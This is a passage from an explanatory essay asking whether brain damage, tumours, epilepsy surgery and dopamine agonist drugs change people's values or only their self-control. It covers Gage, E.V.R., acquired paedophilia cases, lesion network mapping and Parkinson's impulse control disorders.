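Macmillan suggests that the fixed routine of coach driving helped Gage relearn the social skills he had lost. He compares Gage with a woman whose frontal lobes were both severely damaged in an accident at seventeen. She behaved without inhibition for ten years, until she began living with a man who wrote out a list of tasks for her to do in the same order every day. Nineteen years after her accident she could look after herself and do the shopping, although she was still childish and irritable.

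If a routine restores someone's old conduct, the most likely explanation is that it partly replaces self-control. Someone following a list can see what to do next, so she doesn't have to resist whatever else catches her attention. But this isn't conclusive. Bardi and Goodwin describe an automatic route in which repeatedly acting on a value can strengthen it, so years of being polite to passengers might also have made Gage care more about politeness.

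Most journal articles about Gage leave out his recovery. Schleim found 32 published from 1994 to 2020 and set aside seven historical reviews, which were hard to classify. Of the other 25, 23 (92%) said his personality changed and 13 described behaviour like a psychopath's, such as lying or violence. Only four (16%) mentioned that he found work and had a fairly stable life, and one considered causes other than the brain damage. These percentages measure how often articles repeat a claim, so they are not extra evidence that Gage's personality changed. Textbooks often omit his recovery too. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don't tell you about Phineas Gage* (2015) reports that of 21 introductory textbooks covering the case, only four mentioned Chile.

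### Where the iron went

Nobody examined Gage's brain after he died, so researchers have to reconstruct the damage from his skull. The main dispute is whether the rod injured one frontal lobe or both. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and colleagues concluded that it had injured both. They had no scan of Gage's skull, so they reshaped a computer model of another skull to match his measurements. Ten years later, Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos scanned the real skull. The hole in its base is narrower than the rod, so the skull must have hinged open as the rod passed through and then closed. In their reconstruction, the rod damaged only the left frontal lobe, as Harlow had believed.

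Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, used the same scan and fitted the brains of 110 healthy men into the skull. They also found that the rod stayed on the left. On average across these brains, it destroyed 4% of the cortex's grey matter, including about 90% of one groove above the left eye socket, and 11% of the white matter, which carries connections between regions. The injury could therefore have affected areas the rod never touched. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015), in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, found that the severed connections link areas involved in emotion and decision-making.

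The two later studies are more credible than the 1994 one because they used Gage's own skull. If they are right, an undamaged right frontal lobe could help explain his recovery. But bone fragments and a severe infection also destroyed tissue, and no scan of a skull can show how much. *Neuroscience still haunted by Phineas Gage* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that Macmillan also doubts that an average of other men's brains is a reliable guide to Gage's. Even a perfect map of the damage would not show whether Gage lost his values or his control, since the same damage could plausibly affect either.

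### E.V.R., who knew what to do

Doctors know much more about a patient called E.V.R., whose case Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), he was prudent and responsible in his personal and professional life until he had an operation for a brain tumour at 35. The operation left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides of the brain.

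Afterwards he went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice. His intelligence was still superior and his neurological examinations were otherwise normal, so some people thought he was faking. The changes remained stable for eight years. Patients with damage higher up or further to the side in the frontal lobes did not have the same difficulties, which is good evidence that the location of the damage mattered.

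E.V.R. could still reason about social and moral problems. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him on hypothetical situations, he did at least as well as healthy people at thinking of ways to handle social situations, foreseeing their consequences and reasoning about moral dilemmas. But after listing many possible responses, he reportedly remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans. An impulsive man would have chosen quickly, so E.V.R.'s trouble was not simply that he gave in to temptation.

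These tests don't prove that E.V.R.'s values were intact, because a person can know what a good husband would do without wanting to be one. A better argument for intact values is that he failed at selfish goals as well as unselfish ones. On Schwartz's circle, people who come to care less about others' welfare should tend to care more about power and achievement. If E.V.R. had changed in this way, he should have neglected his family but pursued money more keenly, and perhaps more successfully. Instead he lost his money too. He might have come to value excitement above all, but that would not explain the hours he spent on menus.

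Damasio and colleagues proposed that patients with ventromedial damage no longer get a feeling of warning when they consider a bad option. They tested this with a card game. Two of the four packs pay $100 a card but carry penalties of $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but carry penalties of $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually move to the safer packs, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. The patients kept choosing the bad packs and showed no such response.

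Another possible explanation for this result is that the patients could feel that a pack was bad but were slow to revise an earlier impression that it was good. In the original game, the bad packs begin with several wins, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, their patients with ventromedial damage chose about as well as healthy people. In the simple update rule, this slowness would be like a low learning rate for bad news. Such an injury would leave people pursuing things that were no longer worthwhile, without giving them any new values.

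### Damage before the values are learned

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were sixteen months old. One was a woman who had been run over by a vehicle, and the other was a man who had a frontal tumour removed when he was three months old. As adults, both behaved badly in ways that were similar to E.V.R.'s behaviour and sometimes worse. The woman made no plans, could not keep a job and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. She never expressed guilt, and she blamed other people for her difficulties.

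Unlike E.V.R., both patients also did poorly at reasoning about hypothetical moral and social problems. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the early damage had stopped them from learning moral rules, whereas patients injured as adults had already learned them. Two patients are a weak basis for a general theory, and their injuries were not identical to E.V.R.'s. But the researchers reported that both grew up in stable homes with normal siblings, so bad parenting is an unlikely explanation.

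In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported a similar difference in a larger group. People who had suffered ventromedial damage in childhood were more likely than others to approve of harming someone for selfish reasons, such as killing an annoying boss. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood did not show this pattern. The earlier the damage, the more selfish the judgments tended to be.

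If this is right, the ventromedial cortex helps people acquire values, but adults who lose it can still retain much of what they learned. The woman's values didn't change abruptly, because she may never have had the usual ones. But her case shows what missing values might look like. She felt no guilt and didn't understand the rules she had broken, whereas E.V.R. at least still understood such rules.

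### Sacrificing one person to save several

The strongest evidence that brain damage in adulthood can change values comes from responses to moral dilemmas. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave imaginary dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage, twelve people with other brain damage and twelve healthy people. In one, a group is hiding from soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and smothering the baby would save everyone else. The ventromedial patients were more willing than either comparison group to approve of such sacrifices.

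Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues found much the same pattern in a separate group of Italian patients that year. In 2011 Koenigs's former colleagues at the University of Iowa found it again, including in dilemmas where the person caused the harm indirectly. The basic result seems fairly solid, although the groups were small and some of the studies probably drew on the same pool of patients.

This result is harder to interpret. The patients might have come to care more about the total number of lives saved, which would be a change in values. But their other judgments were mostly normal, and they rejected harm as firmly as anyone when it served only a selfish purpose. A simpler explanation is that the patients feel less of the strong aversion most people have to smothering a baby. They may value life as they always did but give less weight to how the killing is done.

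Other studies also make it unlikely that these patients had a general concern for welfare. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients play the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Someone who cared only about the total benefit would accept any offer above zero. The ventromedial patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues found that such patients were also unusually lenient about attempted murder when nobody was harmed, which suggests that they gave less weight to intentions. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected to the 2007 study because many of its dilemmas did not clearly set the greater good against a moral rule.

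None of these researchers knew how the patients would have answered before the damage. They compared injured people with uninjured people, so they could show that the groups differed but not how much any one person had changed. Also, someone who approves of a sacrifice when asked about it might be unable to carry it out.

### From changed conduct to changed values

The argument that a brain injury changed someone's values needs four premises:

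1. The person's conduct changed, and the change lasted.
2. The brain damage caused it.
3. The new conduct shows up in many situations, as it should if a general goal has changed.
4. Nothing else, such as weaker self-control, explains the new conduct as well.

For Gage, only part of the argument holds. His conduct probably changed, but most of the change doesn't seem to have lasted. The brain damage is the most plausible cause, but he also went through a terrifying accident and a nearly fatal infection. Too little is known about his life to tell how many situations the change affected. E.V.R. is a much better case. His changes were lasting, affected his marriages and his work, and followed a known operation. Only the argument's last premise is doubtful in his case.

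The rival explanations make different predictions. Suppose Marta had a frontal injury, stopped giving to the children's charity and began to insult her staff.

| Explanation | How she sees her conduct | What should help | What else should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | She stands by it | Little, unless her values change again | She gets better at pursuing her new goals |
| Weaker self-control | She regrets it | Routines, reminders, removing temptation | Any goal that requires patience suffers |
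| Less feeling about consequences | She knows it is unwise but isn't moved by that | Having someone else decide, or making the results immediate | Selfish plans fail along with generous ones |
| Trouble reading people | She is surprised that anyone is upset | Being told plainly how others feel | Her conduct when alone stays the same |
| Other people treat her differently | She feels wronged | New company | She behaves normally among strangers |

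A standing order would be a good way to test whether Marta has lost her self-control or stopped caring about children. If she still wants to help them but can't stop herself from spending, we would expect her to welcome it, because the money would leave her account before she could spend it. If she no longer cares about them, we would expect her to refuse.

Gage fits the self-control explanation best. He kept abandoning his own plans, and he seems to have done well in a job with a strict routine. Harlow did not record whether Gage regretted his swearing. Regret is an imperfect test anyway, because frontal damage can make people unaware that they have changed. The young woman's lack of guilt could partly reflect this unawareness.

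E.V.R.'s case fits better with a loss of feeling about consequences, or with difficulty revising old impressions. The connection between his goals and his choices seems to have weakened. In Byrnes's terms, his world-model still predicted what would happen, but his value function no longer scored the options well enough to choose between them. If a value is a goal that guides choices, a man whose concern for his family never affects what he does may not really value them, even if he says he does. But E.V.R.'s concern for his own money had also stopped guiding his choices, and it would be odd to conclude that he had stopped valuing everything.

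Some patients also misread other people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients had trouble interpreting emotions that people expressed without words. Someone who can't see that a colleague is hurt may seem callous but still care as much as before. This could explain tactless remarks, but not why someone loses money at a card game that involves no other people.

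The way others treated Gage could explain some of his behaviour. Zbigniew Kotowicz has suggested that people shunned him because of his disfigurement. Schleim considers this exaggerated, since surviving photographs show a presentable man with one closed eye, but thinks the railway's refusal to take him back might have provoked some of Gage's insults. Rejection is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Harlow's first report described Gage as childish and hard to restrain in the autumn of 1848, months before he asked for his job back. But Gage was still recovering from delirium and a coma at that time, which weakens this evidence.

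Together, these cases are good evidence that frontal damage can change an adult's conduct within weeks, but much weaker evidence that it replaces one set of values with another. Some damage may do so, and cases in which a lesion precedes a crime or a change of faith need to be judged on their own evidence. A changed life could also alter someone's values later. E.V.R., for example, may have come to care about different things because he had gone through two divorces and a bankruptcy.

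Tumour surgery offers a way to find out, because surgeons often schedule it in advance. Researchers could measure patients' values before and after the operation, and ask their spouses to describe those values both times. They could compare these patients with people who had tumours removed from other parts of the brain. The main difficulty is that a tumour may have been changing the patient for years before anyone found it, so even the first measurements might not reflect the patient's original values.

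## New desires after tumours, epilepsy and brain surgery

Gage and E.V.R. struggled to pursue goals they already had. Other patients seem to acquire a new desire, and in a few cases it went away after surgery.

In 2000 a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia developed sexual urges towards children. He had been interested in adult pornography since his teens, but said he had never been attracted to children before. A court convicted him of a sexual offence and offered him a treatment programme instead of prison. He badly wanted to avoid prison, but he propositioned staff and other patients, and the programme expelled him. Just before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he had an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. It lay in the orbitofrontal region, just above the eye sockets.

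The man's urges faded after surgeons removed the tumour, and seven months later he went home to his family. Then his headaches came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown. Surgeons removed it, and the urges stopped again. His neurologists, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in 2003.

The evidence would be much weaker if the urges had only started with the tumour and stopped after one operation. Tumours can grow for years, and many other things change in a person's life over that time. The man also had other reasons to improve after the first operation, since he was facing prison and went back into treatment. But none of those reasons explains why the urges returned when the tumour did. Suppose that at each of the four turning points, something unrelated had a one-in-five chance of changing his urges in the direction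 expected from the tumour. All four changes would then match by luck only once in 625 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because doctors are more likely to publish a case in which every change fits.

The quick recovery is puzzling if the tumour had made certain thoughts more rewarding. Months of those rewards should have retrained his value function, and some of the desire should have outlasted the tumour. Perhaps he had learned very little, or some desire did persist and his restored self-control kept it in check.

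A 64-year-old Italian paediatrician with no criminal record also committed a sexual offence against a child while he had a tumour. It was a clivus chordoma, a rare, slow-growing tumour of the bone at the base of the skull, and it pressed on his orbitofrontal cortex and hypothalamus. His wife had noticed him becoming irritable about two years earlier, and he had since stolen postcards from museum shops. He had also taken up photography, and Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician* reports that he took thousands of pictures a day. When the police arrested him, he didn't seem to understand how serious his conduct was. All these changes receded after surgery. Camperio Ciani, Scarpazza and colleagues add in *Profiling acquired pedophilia* that he then felt strong guilt.

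His doctors proposed that pressure on the hypothalamus had changed what he desired, that pressure on the orbitofrontal cortex had weakened his restraint, and that neither would have been enough alone. If they are right, and the hypothalamus is part of the steering subsystem, as Byrnes proposes, then the tumour altered the rewards themselves. But one patient with damage in both places cannot show that both were necessary, and the schoolteacher developed similar urges with a frontal tumour.

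### Appetites after damage to the right side of the brain

In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from monkeys. The animals lost their fear, put almost anything in their mouths and became sexually indiscriminate. People with temporal lobe damage sometimes develop part of this pattern, which is called Klüver-Bucy syndrome.

In 2010, the neurologists Orrin Devinsky and Oliver Sacks helped describe a man whose surgeons had removed parts of his right temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he overate, became irritable and distractible, wanted sex far more often, and began to use illegal pornography. Another man, who had a right temporal lobectomy at 41, became foul-mouthed and preoccupied with sex, and craved sweets.

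At the first man's trial, the prosecution argued that he must have had some control, because he had looked at the pornography at home and not at work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that his control was normal. A person with weakened restraint may resist the urge in an office, where colleagues can see the screen, but give in when he is alone at night.

These patients' appetites became stronger and also less selective. The surgery often removes the amygdala, which helps the brain learn what each thing is worth. If a patient loses what he had learned about which foods or partners are suitable, he may start to pursue things that had never attracted him, without having had a hidden wish for them.

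Some patients become more selective instead. In 1997 the Swiss researchers Marianne Regard and Theodor Landis described gourmand syndrome, a preoccupation with fine food that begins after brain damage. One patient, a political journalist, had shown no special interest in food before his stroke. Afterwards he thought about it constantly and became a food columnist. Regard and Landis then looked for the syndrome among 723 patients with known or suspected brain lesions. They found it in 36, and in 34 of those the damage involved the front part of the right hemisphere.

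Gourmand syndrome is the best evidence here that damage can create a desire. The journalist became choosy about food and built a career around it, whereas if he had only lost self-control, we would expect him to eat more of whatever was nearest. Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain also had dull hospital meals and long weeks of recovery, so these probably don't explain the interest in food. But nobody had measured the gourmand patients' interest in food before the damage, so some may have had a mild interest that grew.

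Of the 36 patients with the syndrome, 34 had damage in the right front part of the brain, but a patient with damage there could still be unlikely to develop it. If 200 of the 723 patients had such damage, for example, only 17% of them developed the syndrome.

### Created or released

Burns told CBS News that the tumour might have released urges the schoolteacher already had. It could also have created them. His behaviour alone can't show which happened, because a person acts on an urge when it is stronger than their restraint, and a tumour could strengthen the urge or weaken the restraint.

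Suppose Marta's restraint has a strength of 5, her urge to shop 4 and her urge to eat rich food 3, so she resists both urges. An injury that lowered her restraint to 2 would make her both overspend and overeat. An injury that raised her urge for rich food to 6 would make her overeat but would not change her shopping. Her family would see a new passion for food in both cases, and would need to look at the rest of her behaviour to tell which change had occurred.

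| | If damage creates the desire | If damage releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | No sign of it, even in private thoughts | Private thoughts or a mild interest |
| Onset | After the damage, perhaps on its own | As restraint weakens, along with other lapses |
| Insight | The desire feels foreign, or the person embraces it | The person recognises an old temptation and usually knows it is wrong to act on it |
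| Planning | Can be careful and secret | Impulsive and open |

Both views can be true of one patient, and damage can also impair insight or planning directly. The schoolteacher's case fits both. He knew his conduct was wrong, went to great lengths to hide it, and denied any earlier attraction to children, which fits a new desire. But he also pestered adults when it was plainly against his interests, which fits weakened restraint. The paediatrician's postcards and open offending fit weakened restraint too, but his photography looks more like a new enthusiasm.

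*Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* describes two professional men who developed paedophilic behaviour late in life. One had frontotemporal dementia, and the other had scarring in both hippocampi. Both had become more sexually active in general, and Mario Mendez and colleagues suggest that this increase unmasked a predisposition.

By 2021 doctors had published at least 64 cases of paedophilic behaviour after brain damage or disease. Of the 26 patients whose reports covered their earlier sexual interests, 21 had shown no earlier interest in children. This seems to favour the view that the damage or disease created a new desire, but a man facing trial has a strong reason to deny earlier attractions, and his family may never have known about them.

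Two other patterns favour release. Most of the patients showed other impulsive behaviour, such as stealing, overeating or making advances to adults. Only one of the 64 was a woman, although women also get tumours and dementia. If damage could create this desire in anyone, more of the cases should be women. Perhaps the damage has to act on something more common in men, whether a hidden attraction or just a stronger sex drive. Another possible reason for the imbalance is that doctors and police overlook such behaviour in women.

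### Acquired and developmental cases

In most men with paedophilia, the attraction appears by adolescence or early adulthood and lasts, and no brain damage is known to have caused it. Researchers call this form developmental, and they call the form that follows brain disease acquired. Camperio Ciani and colleagues compared the two to help courts decide which defendants need a brain scan. They collected 22 published acquired cases, then examined the files of 66 men convicted in northern Italy, seven of whom had a confirmed neurological cause. They used a program to sort the 66 men into two groups by similarity, and all seven were in the smaller group.

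| Feature | Published acquired cases | Smaller group (25 men, including the seven) | Larger group (41 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not plan the offence | 10 of 10 | 80% | 29% |
| Did not try to hide it | 11 of 12 | 84% | 17% |
| Confessed spontaneously | 8 of 8 | 40% | 2% |
| Felt guilty | 6 of 8 | 32% | 0% |
| Had no earlier sexual offence | 18 of 18 | 100% | 51% |
| Was over 50 | 17 of 22 | 64% | 20% |

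If the program had sorted the men at random, all seven men with a neurological diagnosis would have ended up in the smaller group about once in 1,600 attempts. However, that diagnosis appears to have been one of the 17 characteristics the program used for sorting, so the result is partly circular. Courts are also more likely to order a scan for an elderly man who offends openly and confesses at once. The other 59 men never had a neurological examination, so a man who had a tumour but hid his crimes carefully would have been classed as developmental. Camperio Ciani and colleagues suspect that some of the other 18 men in the smaller group had undetected brain disease. That is possible, but some may have been older first offenders.

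Only ten of the 22 published reports covered planning and only eight covered guilt, and doctors may be more likely to mention planning or guilt when it is striking. The schoolteacher's secrecy is an exception to the pattern.

Even so, the frequent guilt and lack of planning suggest that many of these men kept their moral values but lost some control over their behaviour. The release view seems to explain most acquired paedophilia better, if it covers a general weakening of sexual restraint as well as the release of a secret preference. It fits gourmand patients less well, since they pursued fine food with care and had no reason to hide an earlier taste for it.

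### Seventeen lesions and one network

Damage in quite different places can precede similar behaviour. The schoolteacher's tumour was in the frontal region, while the epilepsy patients lost parts of the temporal lobe. Lesion network mapping, a method from 2015, tries to explain this by looking for a network that all the damaged places belong to. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers mark the location of each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain.
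2. Using scans of about a thousand healthy people at rest, they measure how closely activity at that location rises and falls with activity everywhere else. This gives a map of the lesion's usual connections.
3. They overlay the maps from all the patients and look for regions connected to most or all of the lesions.
4. They compare the result with lesions that caused other symptoms, to check that the shared regions are specific to the symptom in question.

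The scans come from healthy people because patients have rarely had such a scan before their injury.

In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to 17 people whose criminal behaviour began after a brain lesion. No region was damaged in all 17, but all the lesions were connected to the same network. Lesions behind four other neurological and psychiatric syndromes had a different pattern of connections. The original pattern appeared again in 23 cases where it was less certain that the criminal behaviour began after the lesion. The network included regions involved in moral judgment, weighing options and understanding other people's minds, but not regions involved in cognitive control.

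This seems to count against the idea that such patients merely lose control. But when other researchers mapped 19 cases of acquired paedophilia in the same way, the shared network included an area associated with stopping an action. The two groups of patients were different, so both results could be right. It is also risky to infer what a patient has lost from the brain region involved, because most regions have several functions.

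### Would random lesions give the same map?

A more basic criticism came in January 2026 from van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They noticed that published maps for conditions as different as addiction, migraine and schizophrenia looked very similar. They traced this to the arithmetic, which they reduced to

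map = sum of the rows of (M × C)

M lists which brain regions are damaged in each patient, and C is a table of the connections between all regions in healthy people. Multiplying C by M just picks out the rows for the damaged regions, and the method then adds those rows up. C doesn't depend on the patients' symptoms.

An imaginary brain with four regions shows why this is a problem. Region H is a hub, with connection strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 to regions A, B and C, which are connected to one another at strengths of 0.1 or 0.2. Three patients who began to steal have lesions at A, B and C. The lesions' average connection to H is 0.57, so H looks like the centre of a stealing network. But if three patients with migraine had lesions in the same places, H would look like the centre of a migraine network.

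Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that, in a real brain, maps from 20 to 25 scattered lesions typically correlated at more than 0.62 with a map of how well connected each region is in general. Of the 78 published maps they could compare with maps from random lesions, 70 did not differ significantly, even by a lenient standard.

Even with 17 patients, the lesions could all connect to the same region by chance. If a hub connects to 90% of the places where a lesion might occur, 17 random lesions will all connect to it about one time in six. Searching the whole brain for shared regions also gives researchers many opportunities to find one by chance.

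Supporters of the method replied within weeks. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that the Harvard researchers Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps do contain information about specific conditions. Fox helped develop the method and was one of Darby's co-authors. Siddiqi and Fox say the critics left out the fourth step, the comparison with other symptoms, which is meant to deal with the overlap. Van den Heuvel doubts that any extra test can fix a method that draws every map from one table of connections. František Váša of King's College London takes a position between the two sides.

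In the most useful reply, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (2026), Cui, Zhu and colleagues tested the method against random lesions. They moved each set of lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap, and kept only the regions that had more connections to the real lesions than to the random ones. For 40 lesions that affected vision, the visual areas remained, as expected. Maps for amnesia (43 lesions) and stuttering (20) also passed the test, but no regions remained for migraine (11). None remained for a mixture of 100 lesions from different conditions either, which suggests that the test does not pass just any set of lesions.

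So the method can find real networks, at least for some symptoms. Criminal behaviour was not among the ten conditions Cui and colleagues studied, and Darby's sample of 17 lesions falls in size between the migraine sample, which failed the random-lesion test, and the stuttering sample, which passed. Crime also varies more than stuttering, from shoplifting to murder. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* examined 61 lesions and found two distinct patterns for aggression alone. Until someone runs the random-lesion test on Darby's cases, the hypothesis that a single network underlies all of them is plausible but weakly supported.

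### Most people with such lesions commit no crime

Darby and colleagues looked back at the lesions of people who had committed crimes. Predicting crime would require starting with everyone who has such a lesion, and most of those people never offend. A feature that every offender shares may therefore be of little use in predicting whether any one person will offend. The same problem arises in predicting terrorism from radical opinions.

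Looking at networks instead of single regions probably makes individual prediction harder, because many more lesions count as connected to any given network. When van den Heuvel and colleagues tested 50 artificial lesions, the average lesion had connections above the usual threshold to 64% of the brain. The network method also failed at the easier task of predicting people's behavioural deficits from their stroke lesions, according to a 2020 study reported by Askham.

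The timing also varies. Appetites can change soon after an operation, but the paediatrician's behaviour changed over about two years, and one man's paedophilic behaviour appeared thirty years after a head injury. A gap that long makes it hard to be confident that the injury was the cause.

The location of brain damage partly predicts how a person will change, since orbitofrontal damage makes disinhibited behaviour more likely. But a surgeon looking at the paediatrician's scan could not have known whether he would steal postcards, take thousands of photographs or harm a child.

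Camperio Ciani and colleagues use the evidence more modestly, recommending a neurological examination and a brain scan when an older man with no criminal record offends openly and confesses at once. This is sensible even if most scans find nothing, because a tumour may be treatable and the court needs to know about it.

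## New desires from dopamine drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs can show more clearly than tumours whether a change in the brain creates a desire, because doctors know when a patient started a drug and can stop it. The best-studied drugs are dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. People take them for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-producing cells die and movement becomes slow and stiff, and for restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs.

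*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Weintraub and Mamikonyan, 2019) describes "Ms. A", a conscientious woman who occasionally went to casinos with friends and allowed herself $40 a trip. Four to six months after she started the dopamine agonist pramipexole for Parkinson's disease, she was going more often and overspending. Her doctors quadrupled the dose over the next two years, during which she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She also binged on junk food, though she no longer enjoyed even her favourite dishes. When she stopped taking the drug, the urges went away within two weeks. Similar behaviour returned when she briefly tried another agonist, ropinirole.

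The behaviour came back, as it did in the schoolteacher whose tumour regrew, so coincidence is unlikely. Ms. A knew all along that her gambling was wrong and harmful, so the desire she had acquired conflicted with her values.

### How common the compulsions are

The largest study that Weintraub and Mamikonyan summarise involved interviews with 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. Of these, 5.7% shopped compulsively, 5.0% had a gambling problem, 4.3% binged on food and 3.5% had compulsive sexual behaviour. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed patients for up to five years. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared Spanish patients with healthy people, and *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* surveyed patients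 across Europe. Voon, Schoerling and colleagues (2011), in *Frequency of impulse control behaviours associated with dopaminergic therapy*, studied restless legs syndrome. They sent questionnaires to patients of a German clinic and interviewed those whose answers suggested an impulse control problem.

| Source | People | When affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and Mamikonyan | 3,090 Parkinson's patients | At the interview | 17.1% on an agonist, 6.9% of the rest |
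| *Non-motor symptom burden* | 613 Parkinson's patients, 179 healthy people | At the survey | 12.7% of patients, 1.6% of healthy people |
| PRISM | European Parkinson's patients | At the survey | About 45% |
| Corvol and colleagues | 306 Parkinson's patients unaffected at the start | At any time in five years | 51.5% of those who ever took an agonist, 12.4% of the rest |
| Voon and colleagues | 140 restless legs patients | At the survey | 7.1% |

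The figures of 17.1% and 51.5% are compatible because many more people have a compulsion at some point over five years than on any one day. The PRISM figure is high partly because it includes excessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medicines.

Patients often hide these behaviours. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 349 studies. In one of them, from Switzerland, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55% of patients, but only 17% of patients reported it themselves.

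Parkinson's disease alone doesn't seem to cause the compulsions. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports that 17.5% of untreated patients screened positive for at least one compulsion, about the same share as healthy people. None of them met the full diagnostic criteria, so a screening questionnaire can pick up many mild cases.

Agonists probably cause much of the difference between users and non-users, but perhaps not all of it. Doctors often prescribe agonists to younger patients to delay starting levodopa, the standard drug that the brain converts into dopamine, and younger patients are more prone to compulsions anyway. Corvol and colleagues' estimate for non-users is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8% to 30.0%, because few of their patients had never taken an agonist.

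### Dose, duration and who is at risk

Corvol and colleagues found that higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more compulsions. In Voon and colleagues' study, restless legs patients with compulsions took, on average, more than twice the agonist dose of those without. But the study of 3,090 patients found no effect of dose, and Wolfschlag and colleagues report many other negative results. A survey at a single time can miss a real effect if doctors have already lowered the dose for patients who developed compulsions.

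Patients can also absorb and clear the same dose differently, so Staubo, Fuskevåg and colleagues (2025), in *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, measured the drug in the blood of 100 patients three times in a day. Total exposure to ropinirole had a correlation of 0.27 with compulsive behaviour, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in that behaviour between patients. For pramipexole the correlation was 0.03, but only 34 patients took it, too few to rule out a correlation as large as ropinirole's. Longer dopamine treatment was associated with more compulsive behaviour for both drugs.

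Restless legs syndrome usually requires only low doses of dopamine agonists, but long-term use can make the symptoms worse, and doctors may then raise the dose. *High national rates of high-dose dopamine agonist prescribing for restless legs syndrome* (Winkelman, 2021) found that 19.1% of American patients with the syndrome were on more than the recommended maximum.

Patients are at higher risk if they developed Parkinson's disease young, smoke, seek novelty, or have a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems. Men more often develop sexual compulsions, and women more often buy or eat compulsively. Genes also affect the risk. Weintraub and Mamikonyan describe a study of newly diagnosed patients starting treatment, in which the heritability of these behaviours was 57% and adding 13 genetic variants to the clinical risk factors improved prediction.

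These factors are more useful for deciding which patients to watch closely than for predicting how any one of them will behave. Voon and colleagues' statistical model, which included dose, age of onset and drug history, explained 52% of the variation in risk but apparently identified only 43% of the affected patients. It would probably do worse on new patients, because it was fitted to just ten affected people, all women.

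The timing is even harder to predict. If the risk in Corvol and colleagues' study was steady, a user had about a 1% chance of developing a compulsion each month. In another study, half of the compulsions took more than 23 months to appear.

### After the drug stops

Most patients seem to improve after stopping an agonist, though few as quickly as Ms. A. In Corvol and colleagues' study, compulsions went away gradually. In the PRISM survey, most kinds of compulsion were less common in people who had stopped agonists than in those still taking them.

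*Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, by Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, seems to contradict this. Of 78 affected patients followed for an average of 4.4 years, 53.8% still had a compulsion at the end. But doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2% of them and to cut the dose by more than half in another 12.8%. The study therefore shows that compulsions often last under continued treatment, but it provides little evidence about what happens without the drug.

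Stopping the drug can be difficult because some patients have withdrawal symptoms such as panic attacks, depression and cravings for it, and their movement may get worse. None of the affected patients in Voon and colleagues' study had blamed the drug, and none felt impaired enough to give it up completely, though they agreed to a lower dose or a combination with other drugs. Perhaps they had milder compulsions than Ms. A, or had come to endorse them.

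### Learning too little from losses

The leading explanation is that agonists weaken learning from disappointments. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and pause when it is worse. According to *The neurobiology of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, an agonist keeps stimulating the D2 family of dopamine receptors during these pauses, so the brain doesn't fully register the loss. It still registers wins, partly through D1 receptors.

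The simple update rule shows what this could do. Suppose Marta takes a dopamine agonist for restless legs and tries a gamble that wins 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6. The gamble is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, less than the 0 she would get by staying at home. With ordinary learning, her estimate V of the gamble's value would settle around −0.2.

Now suppose the drug makes negative prediction errors count half. V stops drifting when the average push upwards from wins equals the average push downwards from losses:

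0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.6 × (V + 1)

This gives V = 0.1/0.7, or about +0.14, so a losing gamble now feels worth taking. She can still know the odds, because her world-model hasn't changed.

| Weight on negative errors | Where V settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | −0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0 |
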